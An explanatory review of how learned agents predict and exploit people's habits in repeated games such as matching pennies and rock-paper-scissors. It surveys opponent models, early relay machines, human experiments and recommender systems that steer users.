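# How learned agents exploit predictable behaviour in games and interactive systems

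## What it means to exploit a predictable player

A learning system that repeatedly deals with the same person can often predict what that person will do next and use the prediction to its own advantage. A poker program that detects an opponent folding too often can bluff more. A video service can use a viewer's history to offer another episode when the viewer will find it hardest to refuse. Researchers call this exploitation. The player is whoever or whatever the system predicts, such as an opponent in a game, a user of a product or another program. A habit is any regularity in the player's choices that lets an observer predict the next one better than chance, whether or not the player is aware of it.

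In a strictly competitive game exploitation has an exact meaning, and a children's game is enough to show it.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies two people each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret and then reveal it. One of them wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The loser pays the winner 1. Engineers were already building machines to play this game against people in the 1950s. Let the learning agent take the matching side:

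| | Player shows heads | Player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shows heads** | agent +1, player −1 | agent −1, player +1 |
| **Agent shows tails** | agent −1, player +1 | agent +1, player −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum, meaning the player loses whatever the agent gains. In a single round against a stranger, the agent has no earlier choices on which to base a prediction. In a repeated game, the same two sides play many rounds, and each can review the earlier choices before making the next one.

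A player who always shows heads will soon lose every round. The remedy is a mixed strategy, which sets a probability for each action and leaves the choice itself to chance. If the player shows heads with probability *p*, the agent's average earnings per round are

- from showing heads: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- from showing tails: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

The agent's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given its prediction, which is heads if *p* is above one half and tails if it is below. At exactly one half, both actions have an expected payoff of zero. The same is true of the opponent's actions when the agent plays heads half the time at random. Both players choosing at random with equal odds is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium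 strategy also guarantees a player at least a fixed average payoff against any opponent. This payoff is called the value of the game, and it is zero for matching pennies.

That guarantee limits what a player can win from a weak opponent. A player who tosses a fair coin averages zero against an expert and also against someone who shows heads every time. In games like poker, equilibrium play can likewise forgo most of what could be won from a flawed opponent, according to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026). To win more, an agent has to leave equilibrium, which makes it open to attack too.

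Li and Huang define a strategy's exploitability as the amount that a best-responding adversary wins against it, beyond the value of the game to that adversary. In matching pennies, the exploitability of showing heads with probability *p* is |2*p* − 1|, which is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a player who always shows the same side. This is the worst case, in which the opponent knows the strategy, and an actual opponent may win much less or nothing.

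Best responses tend to have high exploitability. An agent that shows heads every round because the player leans towards heads has the maximum exploitability of 1, because it would lose every round if the player noticed and switched to tails. *StratFormer* (2026) notes more generally that a best response can become highly exploitable when the opponent model, the agent's estimate of how the player will act in each situation, is wrong.

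The same definitions apply in larger games, but they take more computation. A strategy must give action probabilities for every situation a player can tell apart. Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, has 936 such situations. Researchers use it as a test case because a computer can still calculate best responses and exploitability exactly.

### Two habits with the same cost

If a player shows heads on 60% of rounds, each independent of the others, the agent's best response is always to show heads. Over 100 rounds it wins about 60 and loses about 40, a net gain of 20, or 0.2 per round. This is the player's exploitability, 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The agent can find this habit just by counting heads, but it needs many rounds to do so, because a fair coin also comes up heads at least 60 times in about one of every 35 sets of 100 tosses.

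A player may show heads exactly as often as tails in the long run but switch from one to the other on 60% of rounds. An agent that keeps only totals will predict an even chance every time and earn nothing. An agent that remembers one round can guess the opposite of the player's last choice. It is right 60% of the time and, from the second round on, earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round, just as much as before. The habit shows up in pairs of consecutive choices. This player produces heads-tails and tails-heads 30% of the time each, and heads-heads and tails-tails 20% each, whereas a fair coin produces each of the four pairs a quarter of the time.

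The two players call for different kinds of opponent model. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes "fictitious play" as the archetypal opponent model. It treats an opponent as a single set of average frequencies, so it can detect the lean towards heads but not the switching. To detect the switching, a model has to condition its frequencies on something in the history, in this case the last choice.

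The 60% figure is close to what people do. In *Making Sense of Randomness*, Falk and Konold (1997) collected studies in which participants tried to produce random two-way sequences. The average switching rates ranged from 56% to 61%, compared with 50% for a fair coin. At stakes of 1, an agent with a one-round memory would win an average of 0.12 to 0.22 a round against players who switch at those rates. People are much better at balancing the total numbers of heads and tails. In *Subjective Patterns of Randomness and Choice*, Falk, Falk and Ayton (2009) point out that when researchers asked groups to imitate a fair coin, the share of heads was closer to one half than it would be with real coins. One of several explanations that Falk and Konold review would account for both findings. It holds that people try to balance heads and tails within the short stretch they can remember, and the shorter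 that stretch, the more they have to switch.

These are averages, and a minority of participants repeat themselves too often, which an agent can exploit equally well by guessing the same choice again. More importantly, most participants were imitating a coin and had no opponent to beat. Falk and Konold also describe an experiment by Budescu and Rapoport in which people competing in a zero-sum game came closer to randomness than people following instructions to be random. So 0.2 a round is a reasonable estimate for someone imitating a coin, but probably too high for someone trying to win.

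Professional tennis is a harder test, because servers want to hide the direction of their serve and have practised doing so for years. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) checked ten top-level men's matches for both requirements of equilibrium play, the right proportions and independence from one serve to the next. If the server and receiver both use the right proportions, the server should win the point equally often in either direction, and the data rejected this at the 5% level in only one of 40 cases. But the serves were not independent, because players switched direction too often. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) examined nearly 500,000 serves and also found that each serve depended partly on those before it, for both men and women, though less so among higher-ranked men.

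Neither result shows that receivers benefit from the pattern. Some extra switching may even be good play, because a receiver who has just returned a serve to one side may be better prepared for another to the same side.

The tennis data also show that a predictable choice is not always exploitable. At Wimbledon in 1974, Ken Rosewall sent 70 of 75 first serves from one side of the court to the receiver's left. His serves were easy to predict, yet he won 71% of the points when he served left and 60% when he served right. Walker and Wooders could not distinguish this gap from chance, though with only five serves to the right, their test had little power to detect a difference. When one action is stronger than the other, equilibrium play can be lopsided. A habit puts a player at a disadvantage only to the extent that it departs from equilibrium, as any habit does in matching pennies.

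### Predicting, responding and steering

An agent that profits from a habit may do up to three different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

To exploit a player, an agent first predicts what the player will do. Albrecht and Stone define a model as a function that takes some of the interaction history and returns a prediction, such as the player's next action. Prediction by itself harms nobody. In one of their examples, a tutoring program models a chess player to point out weaknesses in the player's game.

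Responding means choosing an action based on the prediction. In matching pennies this is trivial, because the agent shows whichever side it expects the player to show. In poker it takes substantial calculation, and because the agent's model of the player is never quite right, the agent also has to decide how far to trust it.

Steering means choosing actions for their effect on what the player will do later. It can't help against the 60% switcher, whose next choice depends only on his own last one. It can help against an invented player who tosses a fair coin until he has won two rounds in a row with heads, then shows heads for ten rounds whatever happens, then goes back to the coin. While he is tossing the coin, heads and tails are equally good responses for an agent that looks only one round ahead. If the agent picks between them at random, the player needs 20 rounds on average to get his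 two wins. If it always shows tails, every head he tosses wins, and the average wait drops to 6 rounds. Either way, the agent breaks even on average while it waits, then earns 10 over the next ten rounds. An agent that steers therefore averages 10 every 16 rounds, or about 0.63 a round, while one that predicts equally well but doesn't steer averages 10 every 30 rounds, or about 0.33 a round.

The same division exists for systems whose only job is to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the thing they predict: a service expects a visitor to like a video, displays it prominently for that reason, and so makes a click more likely. Write φ for the model now in use, θ for a new one, and *D*(φ) and *D*(θ) for the data that people generate under each. The new model's average error once it is in use is then

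Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first term on the right is the error on people as they behave now, and a system reduces it by learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from people changing their behaviour under the new model, and a system reduces it by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An observer therefore cannot tell from a falling error rate alone whether the system has learned to predict people better or has made them easier to predict. How much steering can reduce the error depends on how strongly people react to the model. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm with little power to move its users cannot do better than ordinary learning from observed data.

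### Products and their users

In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model the relation between a user and a platform, such as a viewer and a video service, as a repeated two-player game. The platform makes a proposition (for example, a recommendation), the user responds, and each receives a payoff. Unlike in matching pennies, the two payoffs need not add up to zero or any other fixed sum. Economists call such games general-sum.

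Suppose an audio app predicts that a commuter will press play at eight in the morning and let whatever comes on run to the end. The app can use this prediction to queue the news programme she would otherwise have searched for, which is worth, say, 1 to her and 1 to the app. Or it can use the same prediction to queue a sponsored show that she dislikes but will not turn off while driving, which is worth 2 to the app and −1 to her. In matching pennies, however, the agent cannot use a correct prediction to leave the player better off.

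Cen and her co-authors call a user strategic if she considers how her behaviour will affect what the platform shows her later. For instance, she might not click on a post that interests her because she does not want a feed full of similar ones. They show that if the platform's algorithm is fixed and the two sides' interests are sufficiently aligned, such a user can raise the platform's payoff as well as her own. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, any increase in her payoff would reduce the platform's by the same amount.

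In matching pennies, an average payoff above zero is exploitation, and the size of the excess measures it. Outside zero-sum games, there may be no single baseline to measure from, because a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Exploitation in these games therefore has to mean gaining from a player's habit at that player's expense, and people can disagree about what counts as an expense and what to compare it with.

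A product seldom observes its user's payoff, so its designers train it on a proxy objective, a measured quantity such as clicks or ratings that stands in for what they want. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that the company had designed its search results and suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even from people who then abandoned the video. Viewers' habit of clicking on certain thumbnails raised the measured score but did little for the viewers. YouTube then switched to favouring videos that increased the time people spent watching. Watch time is a closer proxy but still an imperfect one, because people also watch things they later wish they had not.

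When a platform optimises a proxy such as engagement, the user can lose a lot even if the platform gains little from that loss. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies this in a mathematical model of a system that repeatedly suggests items to one user. The policy that maximises engagement differs from the one that maximises the user's benefit, but the paper also constructs a policy that comes close to the best achievable on both measures. In this model, the platform could therefore avoid most of the harm to the user with very little loss of engagement.

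## How machines learn a player's habits

In the examples so far, the agent already had the right kind of opponent model for the habit it faced. Against a stranger, an agent has to find out during play whether the person favours one side, switches too often or follows a more complicated rule. It has little evidence, because a few hundred rounds is a long game for a person, and the person may change habits halfway through. Designers therefore have to decide how quickly the agent should discard old evidence.

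### Two machines built from relays

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a machine called SEER to play matching pennies against his colleagues. Its memory consisted of relays, which are electrically operated switches. The abstract of his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, gives a commercial motive: the telephone industry had to serve many people whose needs kept changing, and a computer that adjusted itself to them might be valuable.

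SEER took the matching side. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, set out its rules and rebuilt it in software. Before each round the machine classifies its situation by three facts:

- whether it won or lost the round before last
- whether it then repeated its own choice or switched
- whether it won or lost the last round

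Each fact has two possible values, which makes eight states. For each state, SEER stores a counter and a record of whether it won each of the last two rounds it played in that state. The counter starts at zero and stays between −3 and +3. After a round, SEER adds 1 to that state's counter if repeating its previous choice would have won, and subtracts 1 if switching would have won. A positive count favours repeating and a negative count favours switching. SEER always follows the counter if it won both of the last two rounds in that state, and follows it three times out of four if it won one of them. If it lost both, it chooses at random with equal odds.

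Suppose SEER has just lost a round, switched and won. The counter for that state stands at +2, and SEER won the last two times the state came up, so it repeats its choice. If the player shows the other side, SEER loses and the counter drops to +1. The next time this state comes up, SEER will repeat with a probability of three quarters. If it repeats and loses again, the counter falls to zero, and the next time SEER will repeat or switch with equal probability. While SEER is choosing at random, a player who has worked out how it responds in this state can't exploit that knowledge.

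Because the counter stops at 3, four contrary choices are enough to reverse its prediction, however often a player has done the same thing in a given state. This helps when a player changes habits, but it makes SEER poor at learning a weak, steady habit. For example, the 60% switcher loses 0.2 a round to an agent that always predicts a switch. In the long run, each of SEER's counters favours the right prediction about 75% of the time and the wrong one about 15%, and stands at zero for the rest. An agent that always followed the counters would earn about 0.12 a round against him. SEER earns roughly 0.07 because it follows its counters less often after losses.

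SEER still came out ahead against people, winning 5,218 of 9,795 plays (53%), a net gain of about 0.065 wins per play (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*). The margin is small but too large to attribute to luck. In that many plays, a machine choosing at random would very rarely finish more than 150 wins above half, and SEER finished about 320 above.

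The mathematician Claude Shannon, also at Bell Laboratories, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It uses the same eight situations but describes them from the player's side, which gives the same information because one side wins exactly when the other loses. Unlike the other machine, it stores only what the player did the last two times each situation arose. If the player repeated both times, it predicts another repeat, and if the player switched both times, it predicts another switch. Otherwise it plays at random.

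Shannon and Hagelbarger connected their machines through a third that acted as umpire. Hagelbarger reported that Shannon's machine won "about 55-45" over several thousand games. Breazu and colleagues ran ten games between software versions of the two machines and got nearly the same result, with Shannon's machine averaging 55.8 wins to 44.2 over the first 100 plays. Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, was ahead in three of the ten games after 50 plays but in none after 100 or 200.

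Hagelbarger attributed the result to the smaller machine's agility. Shannon's machine drops a prediction after a single contrary choice, whereas SEER's counter may need several. Dropping predictions quickly helps against an opponent that is also adjusting constantly, but SEER does better against the steady 60% switcher. Against that player, Shannon's machine predicts a switch 36% of the time and a repeat 16% of the time, and otherwise guesses at random, so it wins only 0.04 a round. The contest between the machines therefore doesn't show which would win more from people.

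### Longer memories

Both machines look back only two rounds because relays were bulky. A computer program can look back further. The standard tool is a Markov model of order *m*, which assumes that the next choice depends only on the last *m* choices. To predict that choice, it finds every earlier point in the game where the player's last *m* choices matched the current ones, and counts what the player did next.

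Suppose a player has shown these twelve sides:

H H T H H T T H H T H H

Models with different memory lengths then make the following predictions for round 13:

| Choices remembered | Current context | What came next before | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8 heads, 4 tails (all rounds) | heads |
| 1 | H | 4 heads, 3 tails | heads |
| 2 | H H | 3 tails | tails |
| 3 | T H H | 2 tails | tails |
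| 4 | H T H H | 1 tails | tails |
| 5 | H H T H H | 1 tails | tails |
| 6 | T H H T H H | no earlier case | none |

The model with no memory detects only that the player favours heads. A model that remembers two choices detects a more useful pattern, that this player has never shown heads three times running. Models with longer memories make the same prediction from less and less evidence, and one that remembers six choices can make no prediction. The number of possible contexts doubles with every extra choice remembered, so when the memory is long, most contexts in a short game have not occurred before. In rock-paper-scissors the number triples, so there are 243 possible contexts for a memory of five moves and 59,049 for a memory of ten, in a game that may last 300 rounds.

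A context predictor deals with this by choosing its memory length each round. Breazu and colleagues' version starts with the last round and lengthens the context until it finds at most one earlier match. It then uses the longest context in which the evidence favours one side. Applied to plain heads and tails, as in the example above, this rule would stop at four choices and predict tails.

Their program also records whether each choice won. It counts a switch that lost as evidence that the player will repeat next time, on the assumption that players learn from results. They suggest that counting only switches and repeats might work better against people, but they did not test this.

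Over 100 plays, the program beat SEER by an average of 54.6 to 45.4 and Shannon's machine by 57.3 to 42.7. After 200 plays, it was ahead in all 20 games. Against Shannon's machine, it relied most often on a context of three rounds and never on more than five. It usually beat people too, but Breazu and colleagues gave no figures because they had too few games for a reliable test.

### Two programs tested on people

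In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020), Wang, Huang and colleagues combined several Markov models with different memory lengths. They used either five models, with memories of one to five moves, or ten, with memories of one to ten. Every model picked a move in each round, and the program scored each pick as if it had been played, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In each round, the program played the pick of whichever model had scored highest over a set number of previous rounds, called the focus length. The focus length was five rounds for the five-model set and ten for the ten-model set.

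In one of their examples, the program compares two models after eight rounds. The model with a memory of one move has a total score of 2, and the model with a memory of four has 0. Over the last five rounds, though, the first scored 0 and the second 3, so the program switches to the second. Like the stops on SEER's counters, the focus length limits how long old evidence counts.

The researchers recruited 52 students at Zhejiang University, who knew they were playing a computer and earned money for their points. Each played 300 rounds, and the program finished ahead of more than 95% of them. Its most one-sided result was 198 wins, 55 draws and 47 losses. Its average lead was about 37 points with five models and 36 with ten, or 0.12 a round. Some of the victories must have been narrow, since chance alone moves a 300-round score by about 14 points in either direction. But a program with no edge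 would have lost about as many games as it won.

It is less clear whether switching between models helped. For the 11 students who faced the ten-model version, Wang, Huang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored alone. The combination averaged 35.6 points, less than each of the four single models with memories of two to five moves. The best of these, with a memory of four, averaged 47.7. Models with memories of eight moves or more did much worse, which is consistent with the shortage of matching contexts. The best memory length varied a lot between students, which was the reason for combining models, and against one student the combination outscored all ten. The single-model scores are also accurate only if the students would have made the same moves against a different opponent.

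Tian and colleagues built their penny-matching program around a theory of how people reason about an opponent. In their game, the program hides treasure on the left or right, and the person wins by choosing the same side. A level-0 person, the most naive, expects the program to repeat its last choice and so copies that choice. A level-1 person switches from her own last choice because she thinks the program will expect her to repeat it and will avoid that side. A level-2 person chooses the opposite of the program's last choice, and a level-3 person repeats her own. At level 4 the cycle starts again.

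The program can't observe a player's level of reasoning directly, so it starts with a set of hypotheses about her current level and how likely she is to change levels after a win or a loss. After each round, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted her choice and lower the probability of the others. The model can represent a player who changes how she reasons during the game, but only if she changes in a way its designers included.

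Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random. They faced the programs in random order and did not know there were two. The predicting program beat 27 of the 30. The random program's average winnings stayed close to zero, as expected, so the predicting program's gain came from prediction rather than a quirk of the game. It could have won more by always playing its best response, but its choices included some randomness to make its method harder for people to work out.

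Every participant in both experiments was new to the program, so the results don't show how long such an advantage would last against people who had practised against it or knew how it worked.

### Recurrent networks and earlier players

In all the designs so far, a person decided which facts about the past the machine should use. A recurrent neural network learns this from data. It processes a game one round at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state, which serves as a summary of everything up to that point. In the simplest version, described by Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, the update is

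*h*ₜ = σ(*W*ₓ*x*ₜ + *W*ₕ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

Here *x*ₜ describes the latest round, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old summary and *h*ₜ is the new one. The function σ keeps the values within a fixed range. Training adjusts the weights *W*ₓ and *W*ₕ and the constants *b* until the player's next choice can be predicted well from the summary. A common refinement, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also learns how much of the old summary to keep at each step.

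Such a summary can hold information that a fixed window misses. For example, a player might show tails after every third loss, however many wins come in between. A Markov model would need a window long enough to contain all three losses, and separate counts for every way of spacing them. A recurrent network could in principle keep a running count of losses instead.

Unlike the earlier machines, networks can learn before they face a player. SEER started every game with its counters at zero, but a network can train on thousands of other people's games and make predictions as soon as a new player starts. Researchers also use such networks to simulate people when training other agents.

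Lin and colleagues trained small LSTMs on records of two psychological tasks. In the first, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each is tempted to take advantage of the other. The researchers collected 8,257 sequences of nine rounds from eight earlier publications. The network's average squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard statistical forecasting method and 0.75 for a regression model from earlier research. The regression model is a weak baseline, because always forecasting a 50% chance of cooperation would give an error of 0.25. In the second task, 617 people repeatedly chose among four decks of cards with different payoffs, and the network again had a lower error than the statistical method, 0.011 compared with 0.015. In both tasks the network only predicted recorded choices and never played against anyone, and the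 people in the card task had no opponent.

Habits can also carry over from one game to another. Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, used records of people playing 12 two-player games for 200 rounds each. They trained networks on 11 of the games and tested them on the twelfth. Given only the last 20 rounds of both players' choices, the best network predicted the next choice correctly 79.5% of the time. Adding the payoffs to its input did not improve its accuracy when the input included more than about 11 rounds of history.

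The best network was convolutional. It scans a fixed window of recent rounds for short patterns and keeps no running summary. An LSTM scored only 74.5%, about the same as the rule that people will repeat their last choice, so a recurrent network isn't always better. Players in these 12 games did repeat their last choice about three quarters of the time, which is surprising because people in the coin-imitation studies switched too often. A machine that assumed every player switches too much would have done badly here. Players may have repeated themselves partly because some of these games, unlike matching pennies, favour one action over the other.

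Kolumbus and Noti estimated how much the predictions would help an opponent. A player who best-responded to the convolutional network's predictions would have earned 87.5% of what was possible with perfect foresight, compared with 78.3% for a player who knew only the overall frequency of each action. The calculation assumes that the recorded choices would have stayed the same, though real people might have changed their play once they started losing.

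What a network learns depends on the situations in its training data. In *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026) studied how people predict a sequence of two symbols. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate the guesses of their 1,400 participants. They began with sequences in which each symbol was independent of the one before it. They then searched for the kind of sequence on which the network would perform worst compared with an ideal learner, had 100 people try it, added the results to the training data and repeated these steps.

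The first sequence that the search picked alternated almost perfectly between the two symbols. People noticed the alternation, but the original network could not detect it because it had learned to track only how often each symbol appeared. After five such sequences were added to its training data, the network had started to track pairs of consecutive symbols. Networks trained on these sequences had a smaller worst-case error on human guesses than networks trained on randomly chosen ones. The study shows that a model can appear accurate in the situations used to train it and still miss a whole class of habits. It doesn't measure how predictable people are in a contest, because the participants were making predictions and had no reason to hide them.

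### People and language models against the same bots

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also play repeated games when given the earlier rounds as text, but early versions played poorly. In a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play in ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people in games of 300 rounds. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people each played against one of 15 simple programs, or bots. The researchers had four language models play 20 games against each bot. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule on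 90% of rounds, for example by playing whatever beats the other side's last move. The other eight adapt by counting patterns in the other side's moves and playing to beat the move they predict.

| Bots | What the bot's choice depends on | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, fixed | one side's last move | well above chance | well above chance, and better than people overall | well above chance |
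| 5–6, fixed | its own last move and the last result | near chance | clearly better than people | near chance |
| 7, fixed | its own last two moves and the last result | near chance | near chance | near chance |
| 8–15, adaptive | patterns in the other side's moves | below equilibrium against the two hardest | better than people against all eight; slightly above equilibrium against the two hardest | below equilibrium against the two hardest |

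Much of the gap between people and the three stronger models came from how quickly they learned. Against the fixed bots, these models neared their best win rate sooner than people did, but people eventually reached a similar rate. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suspect this was because it handled long histories badly.

The language models also had the advantage of receiving the complete record of the game before every move, whereas people saw the result of each round and had to remember the earlier ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from having a written record rather than from reasoning better about it.

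To find out how each player made its choices, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes short programs and keeps revising the ones that score best. A program scored well if it predicted a player's next move accurately and was easy to read. The researchers then chose one program for people and one for each language model, picking the simplest whose accuracy was close to the best.

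All of the chosen programs contain an opponent model, but the models differ in size. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B keep three numbers, one for how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models keep a three-by-three table of how often each move follows each of the three moves. The program for GPT 5.1 keeps a three-by-three-by-three table based on the opponent's last two moves. These are Markov models with memories of zero, one and two moves.

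This fits the win rates, but it doesn't show that people only keep totals. A player who only kept totals would gain no advantage over a bot that cycles steadily through rock, paper and scissors, yet people beat such bots easily. The program that models people can account for this because it also has a table of how well each move has done after each combination of the two players' previous moves. People may pick up an opponent's sequence in the same way, by learning which moves work, without explicitly predicting the next one.

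The programs also describe the average person, so they could miss a skilled minority who keep track of much more. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses that fit the data and do not claim that people or language models work this way.

All the authors worked at Google during the study, and Google makes two of the models they tested, as the paper discloses. They collected the language models' games in November and December 2025. Both companies have since released newer models, so the results are probably a poor guide to what current systems can do.

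None of the language models in the study played against a person. A fixed bot follows the same rule for 300 rounds, while people change their approach and may try to avoid being predictable. The only machines the study shows exploiting people are the adaptive bots, which use only tables of counts. The bot that the researchers rate as hardest uses the last result and what the person did the time before to predict whether the person will repeat or change moves. Shannon's machine used almost the same information.

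## Whether people notice and break their own patterns

The adaptive bots in that comparison came from an experiment on what people do when an opponent exploits their habits. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, had 194 students play 300 rounds each against one of eight bots. They excluded two students, one because of a technical fault and one for clearly not trying. The students saw each result immediately, along with both running scores, but nobody told them who or what their opponent was.

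Each bot tracked a different habit, and several of them counted steps instead of moves. A player can step up to the move that beats the previous move (paper after rock), step down to the move that loses to it (scissors after rock), or repeat it. A bot that tracks only these three options needs 3 counts. A bot that tracks them separately after a win, a draw and a loss needs 9, and one that distinguishes nine situations needs 27.

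| Counts | What the bot tracked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | the student's steps from their own last move | students won (17 of 21 finished ahead) |
| 3 | the student's steps from the bot's last move | students won (22 of 26 finished ahead) |
| 9 | the student's move after each of their own moves | about level |
| 9 | the student's move after each of the bot's moves | students won |
| 9 | the student's steps after a win, draw or loss | about level |
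| 27 | the student's move after each pair of moves by the two sides | bot won |
| 27 | the student's move after their own last two moves | bot won (4 of 20 students at least drew level) |
| 27 | the student's steps after each combination of last step and last result | bot won (4 of 26 students at least drew level) |

The bots' average leads (their wins minus the student's) ranged from about −50 to about +50. The highest lead works out to about 0.17 a round, somewhat more than the 0.12 that the combined Markov models won from students in Zhejiang. A better bot might have won by more, because these bots simply chose the move that would beat the student's most likely one, without accounting for the risk of losing to another. Students who faced the harder bots did not report trying any less, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the defeats.

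### Beating a bot that predicts

If the students had played randomly, they would only have tied with the bot on average. To finish ahead, they had to predict its moves, which is possible because a bot that always best-responds to a few counts is predictable.

Suppose the bot that counts steps from the player's own last move has recorded 20 repeats, 5 steps up and 5 steps down. It predicts another repeat. If the player's last move was rock, the bot will play paper, so she can win with scissors, which is a step down. She can keep stepping down and winning for 15 rounds, until the count for steps down also reaches 20. The bot then chooses at random between predicting a repeat and predicting a step down. If she now steps up every round, she wins about half the time and draws the rest for another 15 rounds, until the count for steps up reaches 20 too.

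She can get some of this benefit without knowing the counts, by keeping to a step while it wins and trying another when it stops. Against a bot with 27 counts, she would have to do this separately in nine situations, each coming up about once every nine rounds.

It is uncertain whether the students did anything like this. In exploratory analyses for his doctoral dissertation, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions*, Brockbank (2023) simulated players who always took the same kind of step. Against the bot that tracks steps from its own last move, about 36% of these simulated players won by 0.2 a round, roughly 10% lost every round, and most of the others broke even. Students facing that bot favoured one kind of step more than students facing the other 3-count bot. They may have looked for a step that worked, dropping any that failed.

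Brockbank could not explain how students beat the other 3-count bot. Simulated players who always responded to its last move in the same way broke even at best. But his simulations covered only players who stuck to one rule. Switching between steps, as in the example, would leave the three counts nearly equal, and the students who faced this bot showed very little preference for any one step.

### What the 0.958 correlation shows

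Before testing people against bots, the same researchers had 58 pairs of students play 300 rounds against each other (Brockbank and Vul, 2020, *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*). The two players' win totals differed by 19 on average, compared with 11 for random play, so some players were exploiting their opponents. They rarely won in streaks, which suggests they were exploiting their opponents' steady tendencies rather than short-lived patterns.

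The researchers also used each player's frequencies over the whole game to calculate how far ahead an opponent could have finished by best-responding to each habit. For the eight habits that the bots later tracked, these leads averaged roughly 40 to 90 wins, so people missed most of the available gain.

Across the eight habits, the potential leads in these games correlated closely with the bots' actual leads in the later experiment, at 0.958, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The habits that people show most strongly against each other are also the ones that give a bot its biggest leads. Brockbank and Vul suggest that people's ability to change a habit may be tied to how strongly they show it to begin with.

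This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares eight averages, so it doesn't show whether the individuals with the strongest habits lost the most. Part of it may also come from the number of counts in each table. Over 300 rounds, a player choosing at random would appear to give an opponent a lead of about 15 wins with 3 counts, 25 with 9 and 44 with 27. This is because chance makes the frequencies uneven, and the calculation uses the same rounds to find the unevenness and to exploit it. Potential leads would therefore rise with the number of counts even if nobody had habits, and the bots' actual leads rose with it too. The bots' wins are still evidence of habits, because a bot had to predict each move before seeing it.

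The correlation also doesn't measure how much people weakened their habits under pressure. The bots' leads were much smaller than the potential leads, but the potential leads were calculated in hindsight. A bot that has to learn during the game would fall short of them even if the player changed nothing.

### What people change and what they miss

In *Strategic adaptation of humans playing computer algorithms in a repeated constant-sum game* (Spiliopoulos, 2013), people played 100 rounds against each of three algorithms that looked for patterns in their choices. In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The participants changed both how often they chose each action and how their choices depended on recent rounds. People could adapt in this way and still lose to the 27-count bots, because a player can replace one pattern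 with another that is just as easy to predict.

Noticing an opponent's pattern is a separate skill, which experiments with fixed bots test directly. Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, told 196 people they would play 100 rounds against a computer algorithm. One bot usually repeated its move after a win and stepped up after a loss. The other usually stepped down after a win and repeated after a loss. Each followed its rule 80% of the time and chose at random after a draw. A player who knew the rule could have finished about 61 wins ahead of either bot on average. People finished 5 ahead of the first and 19 ahead of the second.

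Against the second bot, players learned to repeat a winning move, which works because the bot tends to repeat a losing one. They did not learn which way to step when the bot was about to change. It is less clear what they learned against the first bot. According to the paper's discussion, they tended to change after a loss, but according to a sentence in its results, they tended to repeat.

Brockbank found a similar limit in the fixed-bot games that the previous section compared with language models' games. Against two bots whose next step depended on the last result, people won about 40% of rounds, compared with 33% for random play. In the last 100 rounds, they won reliably only after draws, so they seem to have learned one part of each rule. Yet in the adaptive experiment, students did about as well as a bot that searched their play for this same kind of habit. People may therefore be able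 to stop a habit from making them lose without being able to recognise it in somebody else. They may just drop choices that keep losing.

*Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), the published version of these two experiments, concludes that people exploit and modify simple patterns from one move to the next but struggle with more complex ones. The reason is still unknown. People may be unable to remember enough, work out the right response in time, or think of the right pattern.

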